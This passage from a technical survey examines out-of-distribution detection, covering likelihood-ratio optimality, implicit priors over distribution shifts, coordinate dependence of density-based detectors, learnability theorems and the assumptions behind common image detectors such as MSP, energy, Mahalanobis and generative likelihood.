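A better guarantee requires a restricted list of shifts. If the list contains only A and B, the coin toss guarantees 40% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate, and no rule guarantees more. *Certified Alpha Capacity* shows that, for a finite list of Gaussian alternatives, the best guaranteed detection rate equals the best average detection rate under the least favourable weights, which are those that make this best average lowest. In the example, the best average is 80% times the larger of w and 1 − w, which has its minimum of 40% at w = ½. At that weight, flagging blur, flagging unusual objects and tossing a coin all have the same average, but only the coin toss has a worst case of 40%.

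A worst-case user therefore still ends up with a prior, and the list of shifts determines it. Adding one shift can change the answer completely. Let shift C consist entirely of ordinary pictures, as might happen if a photographer started discarding the bad ones. With A, B and C on the list, the best guarantee at a 5% false-alarm rate falls from 40% to 5%, which is no better than flagging at random. This happens because a mixture of 6.25% A, 6.25% B and 87.5% C is identical to P, with 90% ordinary pictures, 5% blurred ones and 5% with unusual objects. No detector's average detection rate over that mixture can exceed its false-alarm rate.

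One could exclude shifts like C by requiring Q to differ enough from P, but this requires choosing a measure of difference. El-Yaniv and Nisenson consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions and depends on their order. The divergence of P from Q, Σ p log(p/q), is infinite if Q omits something that P can produce. C omits blurred pictures, so it passes any minimum on this divergence, and the adversary can still choose it. The divergence in the other direction, Σ q log(q/p), is about 0.1 for C and 1.9 for A and B (with natural logarithms), so a minimum of 1 would exclude only C. A user who sets such a minimum assumes that relevant shifts produce mainly inputs that are rare under P.

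### Flagging low density as an assumption about shifts

Many detectors flag inputs with a low probability density under P. By the lemma, this rule is optimal when q(x) has the same value everywhere, even though the rule seems to require no assumption about shifts. The likelihood ratio is then proportional to 1/p(x), so flagging a high ratio is the same as flagging a low density. Järve and colleagues credit this observation to Bishop and prove that the low-density rule also has the highest AUROC when OOD inputs are uniformly distributed.

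Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) make the assumption explicit in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They define the density of the data relative to a reference distribution μ and call an input anomalous if this density is below a threshold. The user therefore models the anomalies by choosing μ and the threshold. Many popular methods, including nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform. They prove that finding the low-density region is equivalent to classifying inputs as either data or samples from μ. A detector based on the density of pixels is in effect a classifier that separates photographs from uniformly random pixels.

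The low-density rule is optimal whenever the likelihood ratio falls as p(x) rises, which can happen even when Q is not uniform. Suppose again that P is a standard normal distribution in the plane. If Q has the same centre and twice the spread, the ratio increases with distance from the centre, so the best detector flags distant points, where P has low density. If Q has the same centre and half the spread, the ratio is highest at the centre, so the best detector flags the points where P has the highest density.

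Inputs concentrated on the most common kinds of data might come from an attacker. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe an intruder who watches legitimate users and then imitates their most common behaviour. In one of their examples, legitimate users produce a rare event 20% of the time and a common event 80% of the time, while the intruder produces them 10% and 90% of the time. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the low-density approach flags half of the rare events and catches the intruder 5% of the time. Flagging one in eight common events gives the same false-alarm rate and catches the intruder 11.25% of the time.

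They also prove that flagging low-density inputs has the best worst-case detection rate among rules that use no randomness, if the adversary's options are sufficiently varied. Roughly, for every permitted attack that favours a common input over a rarer one, there must be another that favours the rarer one at least as much, and equally probable inputs must be interchangeable. This is again a condition on the list of shifts. The result doesn't guarantee a useful detection rate. When the adversary can choose any Q, the condition holds, but the best worst-case detection rate without randomness is zero.

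### How a worse model of P can detect better

The lemma also explains why, in the Glow experiment of Zhang and colleagues, a smaller, partly trained model detected celebrity photographs (from CelebA) better than the true density of P did, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%. The smaller model fit P clearly worse, averaging 3.67 bits per dimension on images from P, against 3.45 for the true density (lower is better). Over the 3,072 dimensions of each image, the difference is about 676 bits.

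This does not contradict the lemma, which guarantees the best performance for q(x)/p(x), not for 1/p(x). The true density of P contains no information about celebrity photographs, and the smaller model's errors happened to bring its ranking of the images closer to the likelihood ratio's. Zhang and colleagues point out that one could even construct a wrong model that is ideal for detecting Q, with a density proportional to p(x)/q(x), provided this ratio has a finite integral. Flagging that model's low-density inputs would be exactly the likelihood-ratio rule for Q.

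The same thing can happen in the example with three groups. Under the true P, blurred pictures and unusual objects are equally rare, so a low-probability rule that has a 5% false-alarm rate and breaks ties at random catches 40% of A and 40% of B. If a badly trained model estimates the probability of blur as 1% and that of unusual objects as 9%, the rule flags blurred pictures first and catches 80% of A and none of B. The error in the model of P has acted as a prior in favour of A. By the same reasoning, the success of the smaller Glow model on celebrity photographs does not show that it would do better on other images.

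### What counts as uniform depends on the coordinates

Even a user who is happy to assume that OOD inputs are uniform has to decide in which coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, base their argument on the change-of-variables formula. If an invertible function f converts a coordinate x into a new coordinate z = f(x), then the density at the corresponding point is

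p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

Where f stretches the line, the probability spreads over a longer interval, so the density falls. With several coordinates, the Jacobian determinant replaces the derivative. It measures how much f changes volumes near x.

Suppose x is the brightness of a picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and P has the density 2x, so bright pictures are more common than dark ones. The table compares a dark picture (x = 0.2) with a bright one (x = 0.9) when brightness is recorded as x, x² or x⁴.

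| Recorded value | Density of the dark picture | Density of the bright picture | What a low-density rule flags at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.8 | pictures with x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | no preference |
| x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.62 | pictures with x above 0.975 |

The pictures and their probabilities are the same in each row, and converting between the three scales loses no information. Yet the rule flags the darkest pictures on one scale and the brightest on another. The conversion from x to x² is realistic, since it is roughly how the brightness values in a standard image file relate to the physical intensity of light.

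A likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because the change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) makes the same point. If Q is uniform in x, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 for the dark picture and 0.56 for the bright one on every scale. But assuming that Q is uniform in x is different from assuming that it is uniform in x⁴. A Q that is uniform in x has a density in x⁴ of about 31 at the dark picture and 0.34 at the bright one.

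Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for practically any ranking of the inputs, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density follow that ranking, even if it stretches only one coordinate. With at least two coordinates, such a change can swap the densities of any two chosen points even if P must keep its overall shape, such as a standard Gaussian.

They also give an example in ordinary pixel colours, using a picture where almost all the pixels are shades of black and a few are white. Most people would choose the white pixels as the anomalies. But the blacks cover a volume of colours a thousand times as large as the whites do, so both have a density of about 0.001. A perfect density model instead flags a particular dark grey, which has a density of 0.0001.

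Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector, but argue that camera sensors, image processing and downsampling already involve many choices made without anomaly detection in mind. Digital images are a partial exception to the mathematics, because they have a finite number of possible values and renaming those values doesn't change their probabilities. The probabilities still depend on the encoding, such as how finely it divides dark and bright colours.

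Some researchers calculate densities from a network's features instead of pixels. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) derives the Mahalanobis distance from the lemma by assuming that OOD inputs are uniform on a sphere in feature space. This may well be more realistic than assuming random pixels, but it is still an assumption about Q. Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation might always make the OOD inputs uniform. Even if one always exists, finding it would require knowing Q, and a user who knew Q could compute the likelihood ratio in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh therefore recommend openly stating the assumed distribution of anomalies. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does so by using a proxy set of OOD images in place of the unknown Q.

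### Inputs that P cannot produce

Zhang and colleagues reply that changing coordinates cannot affect inputs outside the support of P, the region of inputs that P can produce. If P never produces a brightness x above 1, a picture with x = 1.5 has zero density whether its brightness is recorded as x, x² or x⁴. No invertible change of coordinates can rank it above a picture that P does produce. If pictures of house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10 photographs, as Zhang and colleagues consider reasonable, Le Lan and Dinh's argument does not apply to those pictures.

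Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise on either set of images would make its density positive everywhere, so the supports would overlap. This is correct, but it may make little practical difference. If the two sets are far apart compared with the noise, the likelihood ratio still separates them almost perfectly, and only an extreme change of coordinates could reverse their ranking by density. It is harder to dismiss Le Lan and Dinh's broader point that, in general, nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the support of P.

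If every shift of interest lay entirely outside the support of P, one detector would be best for all of them, and the user would need no weights. That detector would flag everything outside the support, which would catch every shifted input without false alarms. However, the assumption excludes shifts such as A and B, because P also produces some blurred pictures and some unusual objects. It also requires the detector to know exactly where the support ends.

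## What can be learned from in-distribution data alone

Seleznova and colleagues make that detector the goal. They consider detection against an arbitrary Q ill-posed and replace it with finding the support of P (support recovery), so the right answer for each input no longer depends on Q. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, by contrast, with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, a picture counts as OOD when q(x) > p(x), so the same blurred picture is OOD under shift A and ID under shift B. They find this counterintuitive because the classifier gives the picture the same label in both cases.

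Support recovery cannot detect shifts that stay within the support, including the one in Proposition 1. Seleznova and colleagues justify this limitation by defining P as the distribution of inputs that the model can classify correctly. But the training data come from a different distribution. A classifier with 85% accuracy mislabels 15% of ID pictures, and a detector that perfectly recovered the support of the training distribution would accept all of those mislabeled pictures.

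### Why a finite sample does not reveal the support

A training set contains no examples from outside the support of the training distribution P. Suppose the training inputs are 100 numbers between 0 and 1. They could have come from a uniform distribution over the whole interval, from one with a small gap, or from one that produces only those 100 numbers. A training set can also miss rare inputs that are inside the support. If a kind of picture makes up 0.1% of P, about 37% of training sets with 1,000 pictures will contain no example of it.

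We can sometimes prove that a particular input lies outside the support. For instance, if the features of all ID inputs lie in a plane through the origin, any input with features off that plane must be OOD, as long as the features vary continuously with the input. This argument can't show that any input is OOD if the ID features fill the whole space.

A finite sample gives only an estimate of the plane (or higher-dimensional subspace). Seleznova and colleagues prove that an input is OOD if the share of its squared feature length inside the estimated subspace is below 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε), where ε is an upper bound on the error in the estimated covariance matrix of the features, and λ measures how strongly the ID features vary along the weakest direction of the true subspace. This threshold is 90% when λ is 21 times ε, but zero when λ is 3 times ε, so no input can fall below it. λ is small when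 a rare kind of ID picture has its own direction. The user also has to know ε and the number of dimensions of the true subspace, which requires assumptions about P.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied which assumptions are enough. They define a domain as an ID distribution and an OOD distribution, mixed in some proportion, and a domain space as a set of possible domains. An algorithm receives n labelled examples from P and none from Q. It then outputs a classifier that gives each new input either a training class or the label "OOD". If there is only one training class and all errors count equally, the classifier's risk is its probability of error,

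(1 − s) × false-alarm rate + s × (1 − detection rate),

where s is the OOD share. With several training classes, wrong labels for ID inputs also count. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk of any classifier that the model can represent, at a rate that holds for every domain in the space.

If every domain is possible, detection is not learnable, because the in-distribution P and the out-of-distribution Q may overlap. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, Q be uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and s be the probability that a test input comes from Q. The two densities are equal between 0.5 and 1, so the best detector accepts inputs in this range if s is below ½ and flags them if s is above ½. A detector that always accepts them has the lowest possible risk, 0.05, when s is 0.1. When s is 0.9, its risk is 0.45, although 0.05 is still achievable. The training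 data contain no information about s, so no algorithm can make the right choice every time. This is a demanding standard, since even a designer who knew P and Q exactly would fail it without knowing s.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar impossibility theorem for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, even though AUROC does not depend on the OOD share. If two domains have the same P, an algorithm can succeed on both only if one ranking of the inputs is best for both shifts. In the camera example, the best ranking for each shift has an AUROC of 88% on that shift, but no single ranking averages more than 85% over shifts A and B. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can reach 88% on both.

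Ruling out overlap between in-distribution and OOD data does not guarantee that OOD detection is learnable either. In ordinary supervised learning, a class of classifiers is learnable if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can divide into two groups in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues prove that with such a class, no algorithm can learn OOD detection for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports, provided that some classifier in the class accepts infinitely many inputs and at least one classifier flags each input.

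They also prove several positive results:

- For fully connected networks, and for detectors that apply a threshold to MSP or energy, detection with disjoint supports is learnable by some network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.
- If there are finitely many possible Ps and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each P, one classifier comes arbitrarily close to the lowest ID risk and to the lowest OOD risk for every Q paired with that P.
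- Detection is learnable if the equal mixture of P and Q has a density between fixed positive limits, a perfect classifier exists, and the model class is not too complex. The upper limit prevents Q from concentrating on the few inputs that the algorithm gets wrong.

Digital images satisfy the condition of finitely many inputs, but this has little practical value because there are about 10^7398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size. One algorithm that works for any finite set accepts the images it saw in training and flags all others. To keep false alarms low for every P, it would need more training images than there are possible images.

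The condition for finitely many Ps essentially requires one detector to be best for every shift on the list, so it restates the original problem. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any algorithm to work universally.

### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri, in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. They ignore the class labels, treat the OOD share as known, and focus on the case where ID and OOD data have disjoint supports, so a perfect detector exists. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any risk and confidence, some fixed number of training examples is enough for every domain. It is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm can reach that risk and confidence by collecting examples until its stopping rule is met, so the number can depend on P. For example, an ID distribution with a million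 clusters may need far more examples than one with a single cluster. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for learning a set from examples of its members, and describes a family of sets that is learnable only in the non-uniform sense.

Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem concerns uniform learnability and uses a version of the VC dimension for domains. A domain space shatters a set of inputs if every way of dividing the set into ID and OOD inputs matches some domain in the space. For example, if the space contains every domain whose ID and OOD supports are more than 1 apart, it shatters the numbers 2, 4 and 6, because each of the eight ways to divide them, from all ID to all OOD, matches some domain. The same holds for 2, 4, 6, …, 2m for any m, so the space shatters arbitrarily large sets. Uniform learning is then impossible under the theorem,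 provided that the space also allows probability to move freely within each support.

To see why, suppose there are six shattered inputs. P produces four of them equally often, Q produces the other two, and every such division is equally likely. Two different training examples identify two of the inputs as ID. Of the remaining four, two are ID and two are OOD, but the training data gives no way to tell which. Accepting all four misses all of Q, for a risk of s. Flagging all four gives false alarms on half of P, for a risk of (1 − s)/2. Any other choice has an expected risk between these two values. With N training examples and 3N shattered inputs, the same argument shows that no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of s and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.1, this limit is 0.1, which is also the risk of accepting every input.

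### Why disjoint supports are not enough

The argument above does not apply to an algorithm that can request more examples, but such an algorithm still fails if the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof starts by supposing that the algorithm's expected risk is at most λ on every domain with disjoint supports.

1. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1. The algorithm almost always stops after at most some number M of examples.
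2. Change P by cutting out a tiny interval around a point y and moving its probability to the number 3. Let Q always produce y. The supports are now disjoint.
3. If the interval is much shorter than 1/M, the examples from the original P would almost never have included a point from it. The algorithm therefore almost always returns the same detector for both versions of P. Accepting y misses all of Q and costs s, so the detector can accept y with probability at most λ/s.
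4. This holds for every y, so the detector accepts at most a fraction λ/s of the interval from 0 to 1 on average. On the original P, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − λ/s. Hence λ ≥ (1 − s)(1 − λ/s), which simplifies to λ ≥ s(1 − s).

If s is 0.1, this lower limit on the risk is 0.09, compared with 0.10 for accepting everything. Counting both kinds of error on the changed domains removes even this small difference. Suppose y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the detector accepts an average fraction v of that interval. The average risk is then about sv + (1 − s)(1 − v), which is at least the smaller of s and 1 − s. So when s is 0.1, no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 0.10, however much ID data it collects.

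The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, which implied that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever a perfect detector exists. Every domain in the proof has a perfect detector that flags a single point and accepts everything else, and the class of these detectors has VC dimension 1.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri start from a general algorithm that considers every domain that could have produced the training examples and accepts an input only if it lies outside the support of the OOD distribution Q in all of them. The algorithm never accepts an OOD input, but it may flag nearly all ID inputs. Further assumptions rule out some of these domains, which enlarges the region the algorithm can accept.

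If the supports of the in-distribution P and the out-of-distribution data are known to be more than a distance τ apart, a detector can safely accept every input within τ of a training example. As examples accumulate, the accepted regions cover nearly all of P. If the support of P also has a known maximum diameter R, a fixed number of examples is almost always enough to bring the risk below a chosen level ε. The proof divides the space into M small cubes, where M is less than (2√d·R/τ)^d in d dimensions, and shows that (M/ε)·log(M/ε) examples are enough. For a risk of 5% and a diameter of ten times the gap, this is about 155,000 examples in two dimensions and about 10^21 in ten. Fewer may be enough, and data that occupy a small part of the space can need far fewer.

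**Smooth densities.** Suppose the supports are disjoint and P's density can change only at a limited, known rate (Hölder continuity). The density must then fall gradually to zero at the edge of the support, so P has little probability close to Q. The algorithm divides the space into small cubes and accepts those with enough training examples. If Q has the smooth density instead, Q has little probability close to P, and the algorithm can accept any cube with at least one training example. A uniform distribution on an interval is not smooth in this sense, because its density drops abruptly at the ends.

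**A convex support.** A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the support of P is convex, the algorithm can safely accept the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex set that contains them. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest, and for a continuous P the expected false-alarm rate is 2/(n + 1), or 2% with 99 examples. In two dimensions, the detector can flag almost every new ID input. This happens if nearly all of P lies on a circle, because the hull is then a polygon that touches the circle only at the training examples. If P must have a density, it can't concentrate on the circle itself, but it can still concentrate in an arbitrarily thin ring, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a low false-alarm rate for every P.

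The table lists Garov and Chaudhuri's results. All rows assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | What the algorithm accepts | Can the number of examples be fixed in advance? | Learnable if the number can depend on P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | No |
| Gap larger than a known τ | Inputs within τ of a training example | Yes, if the diameter of P's support has a known limit | Yes |
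| P has a smooth density | Small cubes with enough examples | Yes, with the same limit | Yes |
| Q has a smooth density | Small cubes with at least one example | Yes, with the same limit | Yes |
| Convex support of P, two or more dimensions | – | No | No |
| Convex support of P, and P has a density | Convex hull of the examples | No, even with a limited diameter | Yes |

Several of these assumptions concern Q as well as P. Assuming a gap between P and Q rules out OOD inputs close to the training data, and assuming a smooth density for Q rules out a shift that always produces the same picture. These assumptions are weaker than a full prior over shifts, since they rule out some shifts without assigning probabilities to the rest, but ID data alone cannot confirm them.

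### Whether images meet the assumptions

The support of a distribution P over photographs is not convex in pixel space. If it were, it would contain the average of any two photographs in it, such as a cat and a truck overlaid in one image.

A network's features might be closer to convex, but the hull algorithm would still need far too much data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) reports how many test images fall inside the hull of the training images, using features from ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet. About 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull with 10 randomly chosen features out of 512, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Adding features can only lower the share, so a hull detector that used all 512 would flag at least 99% of ordinary images. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training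 Sets* (2021) reports that in pixel space, every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of the training images, by 10% of the hull's diameter on average.

There is better evidence for a gap, at least between classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes was 0.212 apart. If new classes are about as far from the training classes as those are from each other, a detector could use a gap of this size. But the gap varies by dataset, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found a smallest distance of only 0.07 between classes in GTS, a collection of traffic signs. Collecting more images could shorten these smallest distances but not lengthen them,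 and some pairs of classes, such as "lakeside" and "basin", may have no gap.

A gap between classes also does not help detect adversarial changes. Attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly change each pixel value by at most 0.031, so a detector that accepts everything within 0.2 of a training image would accept any training image altered this way.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a gap may instead appear in the features of a suitably trained network, and that many popular benchmarks have such a gap. This is plausible for far-OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues note that if the gap is known and the inputs are bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector is consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible as the training data grow. They leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible, because the ID and OOD supports may overlap. An attacker can also close a gap in the features. Seleznova and colleagues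 point to attacks whose inputs produce hidden-layer features that closely mimic those of ID inputs.

Nearest-neighbour detectors resemble the ball algorithm, but users set the threshold differently. The ball algorithm sets it from the gap τ, so it is guaranteed to miss no OOD input, but its false-alarm rate is uncertain until there is enough data. In practice, nobody knows τ, so users choose a threshold that fixes the false-alarm rate, which leaves the detection rate uncertain. The theorem applies to the practical detector only if this threshold happens to be smaller than τ.

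### Whether well-behaved data explain the success of detectors

Garov and Chaudhuri offer two possible reasons detectors do well on benchmarks despite the impossibility theorems. The data may have "certain good properties", and the test cases may be average ones, whereas the theorems concern the worst case. They acknowledge that their positive results do not explain the success of detectors across diverse applications.

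Good properties of the data are only part of the explanation, because they do not make every detector work. For example, the likelihood of PixelCNN++ usually ranked handwritten digits as less suspicious than pictures of clothing, although the two look plainly different. A gap guarantees that some algorithm can succeed with enough data, but an existing detector's score may ignore or reverse the gap. Benchmarks may also be easier than real use, because researchers often build them from separate collections with different subjects and styles, which makes a gap more likely than among the inputs a deployed system receives.

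The suggestion about average cases seems more promising, since the adversary in the proofs chooses Q after seeing the detector's output, and no one chooses a benchmark's Q that way. In the proof for disjoint supports, the OOD input is a single point in a tiny gap in P, which is an unlikely shift for a camera. Garov and Chaudhuri expect that analysing average risk, or letting the detector use a batch of unlabelled test inputs, could give more positive results. But averaging over domains requires weighting them, and the weights on different Qs are a prior over shifts.

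## What common image detectors assume about the shift

A detector's score implies such a prior, even if its designers never chose one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a score s(x) is optimal for a shift if the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) increases with s(x). We can therefore construct a shift that suits a given score by multiplying p(x) by an increasing function of the score, such as exp(s(x)), and normalizing the result, provided its total is finite. For s(x) = −log p(x), using exp(s(x)) gives the uniform Q for which the low-density rule is optimal. Other scores suit other shifts. In the formulas below, a higher score always means that an input is more likely to be judged out-of-distribution.

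### Confidence scores

For a classifier with K classes and logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), the three common confidence scores are:

- MSP: s(x) = −maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x));
- ODIN: s(x) = −maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x̂)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x̂)/T), where T is a constant and x̂ is the picture after ODIN has changed every pixel value by ε;
- energy: s(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

MSP suits shifts that produce pictures between classes, where two or more logits are nearly equal. When the temperature T is large, exp(f/T) is close to 1 + f/T for each logit f, so ODIN without the pixel change ranks pictures by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. Suppose one picture has logits 6, 5 and −11, and another has 4, −2 and −2. Their MSPs are 73% and 99.5%, so MSP ranks the first picture as more suspicious. But the first picture's top logit exceeds its average by 6, compared with 4 for the second, so ODIN ranks the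 second as more suspicious. Energy, which suits shifts that lower the largest logits, gives the same ranking as ODIN, with values of about −6.3 and −4.0.

ODIN also assumes a size, ε, for the pixel change. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, report that there is no principled way to set ε without OOD samples. For a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the best setting they found was ε = 0.01 for house numbers and ε = 0 for pictures from CIFAR-10. Tuning T and ε on the house numbers raised ODIN's AUROC on them from 81% to 96%.

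All three scores fail on unfamiliar pictures that the classifier labels confidently. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network, to distinguish automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10, and then showed it pictures of dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

### Distance in feature space

Let h(x) be the features of picture x, μ_c the average features of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix of the training features around their class averages. The Mahalanobis score is

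s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Suppose the features within a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in a perpendicular direction. Moving 5 units from the class average adds 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the wide direction and 25 in the narrow one. This score therefore works best for shifts that move the features in directions where the training data vary little.

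The nearest-neighbour score is s(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖, where x₍ₖ₎ is the training picture with the k-th closest features. It suits shifts in any direction towards regions with few training features. For example, if the features of a class form a ring, the class average lies in the empty middle. An input there has a Mahalanobis score of zero, the least suspicious value possible, but a high nearest-neighbour score.

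Neither score helps when OOD pictures have the same features as ID pictures. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified these three classes with 95% accuracy. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7% on dogs.

### Two toy datasets with opposite results

Tajwar and colleagues compared confidence and distance on two sets of points in the plane, each with two ID classes. The confidence score was MSP on a linear classifier, and the distance score was the distance to the nearest training point. Both approaches classified every ID test point correctly, so any difference in detection came from where the OOD points lay.

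In toy dataset 1, the ID classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points form a cluster around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier draws its boundary roughly halfway between the ID clusters, through (−6, −6), and the gap between its two logits is proportional to the distance from that boundary. The ID clusters are about 5.7 units from the boundary, and the OOD cluster is about 17.7 units away. If the gap equalled that distance, the confidence would be about 99.7% for an ID point and 99.999998% for an OOD point. MSP therefore has an AUROC of 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100% because the OOD points are about 12 units from the nearest ID cluster.

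In toy dataset 2, one ID class consists of nine points on a circle of radius 2.5 around (−5, −5) and six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8). The other class has 15 points on a circle of the same radius around (8, 8). The OOD points lie around (0, 0), between the outliers and the boundary. The OOD points are closer to the boundary than any ID point, so they have the lowest confidence and MSP reaches 100%.

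The distance score reaches only 32.5% on toy dataset 2 because many ID test points are further from the training data than the OOD points are. The OOD points are typically only about 1.1 units from the outliers, some of which are in the training set. Neighbouring points on the circles are 1.7 units apart in one class and 1.0 in the other, and the training set contains only half of them. Much of the 32.5% comes from the outliers, which lie close together and make up a fifth of the ID points.

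The result also depends on how one measures distance. On toy dataset 2, Tajwar and colleagues tried two other rules, both of which average squared distances.

| Distance rule | AUROC on toy dataset 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training point | 32.5% | The outliers are close to the OOD points |
| Average over the points of the nearest class | 100% | A few outliers have little effect on the average |
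| Average over the points of both classes | 0% | The OOD points lie between the classes |

The rule with an AUROC of 0% would separate toy dataset 1 perfectly, because the OOD points there lie beyond both classes. The assumption that OOD inputs are far from the training data is therefore too vague to specify a detector. In tests on real images, too, no detector was best on all 16 pairs of datasets.

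### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model with parameters θ assigns each picture x a density p_θ(x), and the score is s(x) = −log p_θ(x). Researchers often divide the score by the number of pixel values and express it in bits per dimension. A lower number means a more likely picture.

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained the image generator Glow on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on small pictures of clothing. They expected Glow to assign lower likelihoods to pictures from other collections than to the training pictures, but it assigned higher likelihoods to the pictures from other collections.

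| Training data | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | OOD pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 bits | 3.464 bits | House numbers: 2.389 bits |
| Clothing | 2.902 bits | 2.958 bits | Handwritten digits: 1.833 bits |

The average log-density of the house numbers is 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of new CIFAR-10 pictures, or about 3,300 bits per picture. This corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times as high.

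The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for house numbers, so a few unusual pictures did not cause this result. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, failed in the same way, and stopping Glow's training early would not have prevented the failure. Glow computes the likelihood from two terms, one of which measures how much the model stretches the space around a picture. The failure persisted when Nalisnick and colleagues forced this term to be the same for every picture, even though the term had appeared responsible for the high likelihoods.

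The failure is asymmetric. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference partly by the means and variances of the two datasets. Two Gaussians with the same centre but different widths show the same asymmetry, because points from the narrower one have a high density under the wider one, but not the reverse.

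Likelihood suits shifts towards inputs that are rare under P, but it can fail on smooth, simple pictures. Newer models have similar problems. Li and colleagues used the training loss of a diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, as the score. It did reasonably well on nature photographs but failed badly on photographs of textures.

Li and colleagues give another example in which a less accurate model of P is better at detection. P and Q are normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of P has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model with its mean far below zero reaches 92.1% because it treats larger values as more anomalous. If Q had a mean of −2, its AUROC would fall to 7.9%.

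A likelihood can also reflect distinctions that don't matter to the user. In another of their examples, the ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breed frequencies therefore rates every dog as more likely to be OOD than every cat. That ranking doesn't help detect other animals.

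### Typicality tests

In high dimensions, a distribution may almost never produce inputs like its most probable one. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. A standard normal distribution with that many coordinates has its highest density at the centre, but, as Le Lan and Dinh explain, most samples lie close to a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of coordinates, here about 55. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues illustrated this with a Gaussian distribution over images, in which an entirely grey image had the highest density but the samples never looked like it.

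The typical set contains the inputs whose log-density is close to the average. For a single picture, the corresponding score is

s(x) = |−log p_θ(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p_θ over the training pictures. This score suits shifts that make the likelihood unusually high or unusually low, so it can flag house numbers for being too likely.

The typicality score flags both unusually high and unusually low log-likelihoods, so it detects a drop in likelihood less well than a score that flags only low ones. Suppose the log-likelihoods of ID pictures follow a normal distribution and a shift lowers them by two standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, flagging only low likelihoods catches 64% of the OOD pictures, while the typicality score catches 52%. If the shift raises the log-likelihoods by the same amount, the typicality score still catches 52%, but flagging only low likelihoods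 catches almost none. If a shift brings every log-likelihood close to the average, the typicality score ranks OOD pictures as less suspicious than most ID ones.

### The dispute over why generative models fail

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, observe that a model's typical set and its region of highest density may not coincide. Pictures of house numbers could have a high density and still lie outside the typical set, so the failure of a likelihood test does not necessarily mean the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this the typical-set hypothesis and attribute the failure to estimation error instead. They argue that if pictures of house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10 pictures, an accurate model would give them no probability.

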